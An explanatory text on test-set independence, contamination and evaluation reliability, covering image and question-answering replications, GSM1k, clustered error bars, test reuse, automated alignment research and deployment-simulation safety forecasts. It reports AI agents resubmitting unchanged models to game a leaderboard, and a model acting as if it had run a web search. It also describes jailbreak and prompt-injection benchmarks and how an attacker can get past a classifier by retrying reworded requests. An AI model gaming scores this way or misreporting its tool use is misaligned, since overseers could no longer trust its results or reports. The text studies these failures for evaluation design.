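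The smaller drops of the better models don't necessarily mean that they cope better with new pictures. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. Its accuracy is then

A = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new pictures are harder on average but vary as much as the old ones, Φ⁻¹(A) falls by the same amount for every classifier. For the best CIFAR-10 model it falls from 2.14 to 1.70, and for the random-features model from 1.06 to 0.62. The same increase in difficulty could therefore have cost one model 2.9 points and the other 12.5. Comparing drops in percentage points can be misleading when the old scores are far apart.

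Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to slightly harder photos. Their evidence comes from varying the rule for selecting photos. For ImageNet, at least ten crowdworkers saw each candidate photo and marked whether it showed the object named by the label. The share who said yes is the photo's selection frequency, and photos from the old test averaged 0.71. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed mislabelled photos by hand.

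| How they chose photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photos with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the photos with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The drops in the earlier table come from the matched set, which should have been the fairest comparison.

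### Why the matching went wrong

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the matched photos were harder than they seemed. They explain the problem with a pile of fair coins and a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads each time and seem to match the rigged coins, and only more flips can show that it doesn't.

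The pool of candidate photos contained more poor ones than ImageNet did, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. A candidate that eight of ten workers accepted was therefore more likely to owe its result to luck than an ImageNet photo with the same result. In the researchers' simplified model, matching with n workers per photo produces a mixture, in which a share

n / (n + α + β)

has the intended quality and the rest is no better than the unfiltered pool. Here α and β describe how quality varies in the pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set would be unfiltered in effect. With 40 workers it would be 9%.

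Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each photo. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one, whereas the new set had been slightly ahead in the original measurements. They also found the effect in the original data, where matching on five workers per photo instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points.

Reweighting the new set with the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two methods of correcting for the remaining noise reduced it further, to 4.6 and 3.6 (±1.5) points. After the second correction, each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.01 extra points on the new one, so gains on the new test were no longer clearly larger than gains on the old one. There was still no sign that tuning had hurt the performance of later models.

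Some of the remaining drop may also come from how the photos were selected, because the new photos had satisfied only one group of workers, while the old ones had satisfied two, several years apart. A builder who uses workers' votes to match the difficulty of two sets should also collect votes that aren't used in the selection, and compare the sets on those.

Wrong labels can also make a test set look harder than it is. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 36 models on the matched ImageNet set. They scored 72% on all the photos, 23% on those that an automatic screen had picked out as hard, and 45% on the hard photos with verified labels. Bad labels thus accounted for 22 points of the 49-point gap between the first two scores. Photos that fit more than one label cause a similar problem. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024),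 accuracy on the new ImageNet set falls as the number of fitting labels rises.

### SQuAD with four kinds of text

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) used a more informative design. SQuAD asks a system to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The researchers made four new test sets with the same instructions, pay and cleaning rules, and changed only the source of the passages. They tested more than 100 existing models on the new sets. They also answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, after practising on 500 training questions. The table gives the average loss in F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference.

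| Source of the new passages | Models' loss | People's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The human scores show that the questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews weren't much harder to answer or more poorly labelled. Most of the models' drop in score must therefore come from something that affects models more than people, such as habits the models learned from Wikipedia. Miller and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Differences between the sets in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained little or none of the drop.

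The human scores also help interpret the results on the new Wikipedia set. People lost 2.7 points on it, as did XLNet, the top model, while a much weaker model lost 0.7. Without the human scores, XLNet's larger drop would be faint evidence that the best models had adapted to the old test. But people had not been tuned to any test, so slightly harder questions or less consistent reference answers explain the drop equally well. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of overfitting to the old test.

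Averages can hide what happens to individual models. XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times passages, far more than models with similar scores on the old test. On the Amazon reviews, it dropped from first place to fifth.

### GSM1k

Exposure to the test itself is a bigger worry for language models, because their training text may contain published benchmarks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model.

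The researchers took unusual care to match the difficulty:

1. They asked writers for problems with a given number of steps, in the same proportions as in GSM8K.
2. They discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers even when the reasoning is the same.
3. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
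4. They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier, although so few people can't rule out a modest difference either way.
5. They ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between the sets. This is the right kind of control, but both models are so weak at arithmetic that they had little score to lose.

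Some models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k, and most versions of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the affected models hadn't just memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the models whose scores dropped more also assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text, which would suggest that they had trained on it. The rank correlation was 0.36, so exposure seems to explain part of the drop. Llemma and Math-Shepherd were clear exceptions. Llemma's public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but the model scored about as well on the new set as on the old one. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, although it assigned the old test a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that developers can overfit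 indirectly, for example by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by keeping the model version that scores best on it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) similarly argues that whole fields gradually adopt the methods that suit a popular benchmark, even when everyone acts in good faith.

### What newer work adds

Studies from 2026 deliberately expose models to test data, which gives firmer evidence about the effect on scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of small language models trained from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more. Size therefore does not automatically protect a model from contamination, though all of these models were far smaller than the leading ones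 that did well on GSM1k.

*CoEval* (2026) shows why a control model is useful. A small model trained to memorise 200 public science questions scored 100% on them and 74% on 100 new ones, a gap of 26 points. The base model, without this training, also scored about 10 points lower on the new questions than on the old, so only about 16 of the 26 points came from memorisation. That figure is rough because there were only 100 new questions.

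A third approach, used in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), is to compare each model's answers to the same question in its published wording and in a paraphrase. A model should do equally well on both if it has the skill, but better on the original if it memorised the question. Using the same question removes most differences in difficulty, but the paraphrase keeps the old content and label, so the comparison can't detect shortcuts in either.

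Rankings tend to be more stable than scores, so a company that only wants to choose the best of several classifiers can tolerate a test that is too easy for all of them. But it shouldn't rely on the ranking when the candidates trained on different data. In the *CoEval* experiment, the memorising model beat a leading commercial model on the old questions. The image classifiers that kept their order had mostly trained on the same pictures.

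### Applying the controls

The company can use the same controls on its 12-point gap. Suppose people who worked on neither set label a sample of each, and agree with the reference labels 95% of the time on the old set and 92% on the new. This would mean the new requests are somewhat harder or their labels noisier. The same increase in difficulty would probably lower the classifier's score by more than 3 points, because the classifier started from a lower score. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the people's score fell by 0.24, and the same fall would take the classifier from 92% to about 88%. That leaves 8 points for other causes, rather than the 9 left by subtracting 3 from 12.

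This correction assumes that whatever makes a request harder for people also makes it harder for the classifier. A model that was never tuned on either set can help check this. The team could give a general-purpose language model the written policy and have it label both sets. If it also loses 4 points, the estimate of 8 becomes more believable. If it loses 12, the new set is probably harder for models in a way that people don't notice. The team should also run a few older versions of its classifier, including some that nobody selected by their old scores, and compare the size of their drops and their ranking on each set.

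### The margin of error

The usual margin of error assumes that all items are independent. With 2,000 requests and 80% accuracy, it is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) = 1.8 points.

Requests by the same writer tend to be easy or hard together, so this is too small. As in the earlier formula for effective sample size, m requests per writer with a correlation of ρ make the variance grow by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose only 20 people wrote the 2,000 requests, 100 each, and ρ = 0.1. The factor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the requests are worth about 183 independent ones, and the margin is

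1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 183) = 5.8 points.

The 12-point gap would still be too large to explain by chance, but its true size could be from about 6 to 18 points. Chance alone could explain a 5-point gap. With the design sheet's 100 writers and 20 requests each, the factor is 2.9 and the margin is about 3 points.

Templates have the same effect as writers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if each template yields 25 test prompts and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. In an extreme case, Bayizere declined to draw any verdict from a test set of 17,942 rows made from nine sentences.

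A team that has stored writer identifiers doesn't need to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error that uses the results directly:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on request i by writer c, and s̄ is the average score. The added term multiplies together the results for each pair of requests from the same writer. It is large when some writers' requests are mostly easy and others' mostly hard, and close to zero when difficulty doesn't depend on the writer.

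The formula needs enough writers. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. For small test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups. In its simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

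### One new pipeline is a single draw

A margin of error, however small, applies only to the pipeline the team built. Another team could follow the same design sheet with a different recruiter and different topics, and get a different score. The three ImageNet sets came from one pool of photos, but the selection rule alone moved average accuracy by 14 points. In Geva and colleagues' experiments on OpenBookQA, holding out one prolific writer changed the score by −13.5 to +8.2 points, depending on the writer.

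Spreading the same number of items over several pipelines makes the average more reliable. Suppose true accuracy varies between reasonable pipelines with a standard deviation of 4 points, an invented value. The table assumes 20 requests per writer, 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.1 as before.

| Design | Standard error within each pipeline | Standard error as an estimate of average accuracy across pipelines |
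|---|---|---|
| One pipeline, 2,000 requests | 1.5 points | √(4² + 1.5²) = 4.3 points |
| Four pipelines, 500 requests each | 3.0 points | √((4² + 3.0²) / 4) = 2.5 points |

Adding requests to the single pipeline could never bring its standard error below 4 points. The four pipelines have to be separate, because if they share a recruiter or a list of topics, their errors will be similar and won't average out.

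Several pipelines can also help identify the cause of a gap if they differ in one stage at a time, as Miller and colleagues' sets did. One pipeline could combine new writers with the old labellers, and another could combine new writers with new labellers. If only the second produces a large gap, the labels are the likely cause. Four pipelines are still too few to measure the spread between them precisely, so the team should report each score and not just the average.

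### When the score doesn't fall

Suppose the classifier scores 92% on both sets. It may not rely on any shortcuts that the new pipeline removed, or the new set may be easier. If Recht and colleagues had built only the set with the highest selection frequencies, they would have reported a 2-point gain and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Human scores can reveal this. If people agree with the labels 90% of the time on the old set and 97% on the new, a classifier that handled both equally well should rise from 92% to almost 98%. The unchanged score would then hide a loss of nearly 6 points. Careful cleaning often makes a new set easier. For GSM1k, only 1,419 of 2,108 draft problems passed the stage in which a second person had to reach the same answer. That step removes faulty problems, but presumably also some that were merely hard.

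A shared shortcut is harder to detect, because people's scores don't depend on it. GSM1k's writers saw three GSM8K problems before they wrote their own, and people could barely tell the two sets apart. This close match makes GSM1k well suited to testing whether a model has memorised particular problems. But if GSM8K has stock phrasings that reveal the method, GSM1k probably has them too, and a model that relies on them will do well on both. The harmful-request team should therefore treat an unchanged score as reassuring only if the partial-input test also found nothing and its writers never saw examples from the training data.

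## Repeated use, shared pretraining and other limits

A test set can lose its independence even if nobody trains on its items. If the team scores two versions of its classifier on the 2,000 new requests and keeps the better one, its choice depends on those requests, so they are no longer independent of the model. Each further choice like this brings a little more information about those requests into development. Engineers bring in far more when they read the classifier's mistakes and write training data to fix them.

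### How choosing the best version inflates its score

Suppose the team makes 50 versions, each of which would get 80% right on an unlimited supply of new requests. On a test of 2,000 independent requests, each score has a standard error of 0.9 points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen version would score about 82% on this test but about 80% on another 2,000 requests. If the test had only 300 requests, the chosen version would score about 85% on it.

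Versions of one classifier usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If any two versions' results on the same request have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, an inflation of two points falls to one point.

Choices that build on earlier scores can inflate scores much more. Suppose the team makes 1,000 classifiers that label each request by a coin flip. The best of them would score about 54%. If the team instead reversed the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and let all 1,000 vote, the vote would score about 71% on these 2,000 requests and 50% on any others. The team would need only the total scores to do this. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the general pattern for k models and n items. If nobody uses the test data to choose the models, the error in their scores is on the order of √(log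 k / n). If later choices depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k / n).

Ordinary tuning seems to stay far from this worst case. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and text tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the one that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing by test score never changed which model ranked first. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the model, and the same setting was best on both sets in nearly half the runs. On MRPC, a much smaller collection of sentence pairs, the rise was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

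Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. But their evidence covers a single random search, not manual tuning or years of reuse by many teams. The stable ranking also depends on every model getting the same treatment.

Competitors often don't get the same treatment. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes, let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

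A team can benefit from test runs it didn't make. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that researchers take ideas from published work, which presumably reports only the best of many models tried on the same test.

### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | A separate person or server runs the test and returns only total scores | Developers can't learn from individual mistakes, and outsiders can't find wrong labels |
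| Log of queries | Every run goes on record, with the version and the decision that followed | Staff time, and the log only documents the leak without stopping it |
| Final set opened once | Some items stay unused until the team has made all its choices | Fewer items for development, and a bad result arrives too late to act on without using up the set |
| Scheduled replacement | The team collects new items from time to time | Another round of writing and labelling, and scores from different sets aren't fully comparable |

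Restricting access is not enough by itself, since the coin-flip vote needed only total scores. The evaluator can also add random noise to the scores or report only large improvements. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a "reusable holdout" that allows many rounds of checking on the same data but makes small improvements harder to see. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the plain test set is still the norm.

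Using a final test set only once helps prevent tuning to it, but doesn't make the set independent in any other way. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) set aside a random 20% of each of nine medical benchmarks while they developed a prompting method for GPT-4. The finished method scored 91.3% on these "eyes-off" questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the prompts had probably not overfitted to the questions used in development. But both parts came from the same benchmarks and would share any shortcuts. Ai2's unseen suite for Tülu 3 used mostly different benchmarks, so it tested for more than overfitting to particular questions.

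Replacement is the most thorough remedy and the most expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of items needed for T development steps if each step gets a fresh test set:

n = T ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance that any of the T scores exceeds it. For an error of 3 points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, one step needs about 2,050 independent requests and ten steps need about 33,300. At three minutes a request, ten steps take roughly 1,660 hours of writing, compared with 100 for one step. The formula is conservative, but this workload explains why hardly anyone replaces the test at every step.

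*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests an easier routine of keeping several test sets and demoting one to a validation set after each round. The harmful-request team could use a few hundred new requests for everyday decisions, test each major release once on the set of 2,000, and then let developers read that set while new writers prepare the next one.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) combines several of these safeguards. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

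1. A briefing names three to five benchmarks and the untrained model's score on each, but shows none of their items. It mentions that a hidden benchmark will follow, without naming it.
2. An agent proposes a training method. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or text from a stronger model.
3. The method trains the small model for about half an hour.
4. A separate evaluator returns total scores on the named benchmarks. The held-out data sits under a user account that the agents can't read.
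5. Five agents share their results and repeat the process for up to 48 hours.

The table gives the benchmarks for five of the ten behaviours.

| Behaviour | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Held-out benchmark | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with jailbreaks | HarmBench; two sets from JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | Type of attack and grading |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection; two sets from Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | Subject matter and the use of tools |
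| Deception | Three sets from MASK | DeceptionBench | The incentive to deceive |
| Power seeking | Two measures from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games; InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | The games |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde; PrivacyLens; PrivaCI-Bench | The part of PrivaCI-Bench on the EU's data protection law | The law in question |

On the optimised benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. These figures are somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

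Chen and colleagues then took the leading methods for each behaviour and picked the one with the highest held-out score for further tests. They acknowledge that this turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set. For an untouched test they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the tested model for up to five turns, and a judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and length of conversation. The methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. That comparison reused the held-out benchmarks, so it shows that the methods work on other models but adds no new test items. Petri audits of the larger models gave similar results.

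The selection rules for the held-out benchmarks require the same underlying behaviour and a different domain or fresh scenarios, but not different writers, labellers or graders. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out items come from a benchmark that the agents were also optimising, so the test is close to a re-split of the same data. StrongREJECT and InjecAgent come from other projects and provide better evidence. All of these benchmarks are public, and Claude's pretraining data may well have included text about them, even if the agents couldn't open the files.

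The Petri audits use new scenarios and a new format, but they rely on the same model family as the search, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. The agents' training data contained no answers written by Claude, which removes the most direct route for preference leakage. But 94% of the methods used templated or programmatically generated data, and a Claude agent presumably wrote most of those templates. If Claude models tend to portray deception in similar ways, the training data and the audits would share those patterns.

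Testing on a single held-out benchmark can miss failures on other tests of the same behaviour. In an experiment on prompt injection, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise only Open-Prompt-Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on InjecAgent, the study's own held-out benchmark, but 2.0% on one Tensor Trust set and −11.9% on the other. The researchers conclude that optimising one benchmark doesn't reliably generalise.

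Audits of methods from different places in the rankings suggest that the last part of the search added little. On deception, the untrained model averaged 7.5 on Petri's scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Overfitting to the benchmarks would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on how much such small models can improve. The researchers also audited only four methods for each of two behaviours.

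Some of the agents also resubmitted unchanged models, hoping to score higher by chance. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these were such resubmissions. One of them reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The study therefore supports the claim that methods tuned on several benchmarks can also reduce the same behaviour on a related benchmark and in newly invented conversations. It doesn't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

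### Limits that no collection design removes

Most developers of frontier models don't publish their pretraining data. A team that builds its classifier on such a model can show that the new requests are separate from its own 20,000 training texts, but not from the model's pretraining data. Tests for memorisation can reveal overlap but can't rule it out. Nori and colleagues report that such a test found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised their medical benchmarks, but they warn that it can't guarantee the benchmarks were absent from the model's training data. Requests written after the model's release can't have been in its pretraining data, though their topics and stock phrases could have been.

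The two pipelines also draw on the same culture. If 100 strangers write requests about poison, many will think of the same few substances from crime novels and the news, and a generator model was trained on the same novels and news. Changing the writers removes the habits of particular people but not the habits that English-speaking internet users share.

Even fully separate pipelines can share a mistaken idea of the construct. Suppose the company's policy defines harm as a property of a single message, and both pipelines follow it. A user who spreads a dangerous request over five innocent-looking messages then appears in neither collection. The classifier could score 95% on both sets and miss this user every time. Comparing the two scores can't reveal the mistake, so the team needs evidence from outside the pipelines, such as incident reports or a reviewer who disagrees with the policy.

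A fixed test set also doesn't adapt to the classifier's answers, as an attacker can. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a person who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may do better. Measuring that risk requires people or programs that attack the classifier and adjust their attempts based on its answers.

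### Difference from training and resemblance to deployment

A test set can differ completely from the training data without resembling real use. For example, harmful requests in rhyming verse would be new to the classifier, but few users send them. Last month's chatbot log would closely resemble next month's traffic, but it wouldn't be independent of training data taken from the same log.

Even a realistic set of requests can contain a different proportion of harmful ones than real use does. Half of the 2,000 new requests are harmful. If only one real message in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier gets 95% of each kind right, then among 100,000 messages it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. About 98% of its alarms would be false, so the 95% score, though correct for the test's mix, is a poor guide to what the company's reviewers will see.

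OpenAI has studied the second property directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model counts each kind of misbehaviour in these replies, and the rate of each is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

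When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests. Those prompts also come from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models responded badly, so even a test built from real prompts can be unrepresentative.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. One behaviour they underestimated was the model using a web search tool as a calculator and acting as if it had searched. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Much of this error seems to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from the prompts. Rare failures are also hard to catch this way, since one that occurs once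 in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

Other researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in real traffic. The real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covers three models, WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, when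 guessing would give 50%.

This is good enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to establish a particular rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, so the dataset has few examples of such work.

WildChat resembles real use well enough to be informative, but it may not be independent of a model's training data. It has been public since 2024, so any developer may have trained on it.

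Outsiders can roughly rerun the WildChat half of the comparison, but they can't check the half based on real traffic. Those conversations are private, so OpenAI publishes only total rates, and nobody outside the company can inspect how it sampled the conversations or relabel a few hundred replies by hand. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their "real" rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use and none of the models' use through other companies' products. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, with a method they had updated since then, so readers have to trust that they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

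The same grader also labelled both the WildChat replies and the real traffic. If it misses some kind of deception in one, it will probably miss it in the other, and the two rates will still agree. For some behaviours the grader reads the model's private reasoning, which outsiders don't have access to. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding this reasoning raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. It is also unclear how well WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models, since its users were talking to ChatGPT and only OpenAI has published a comparison with private traffic.
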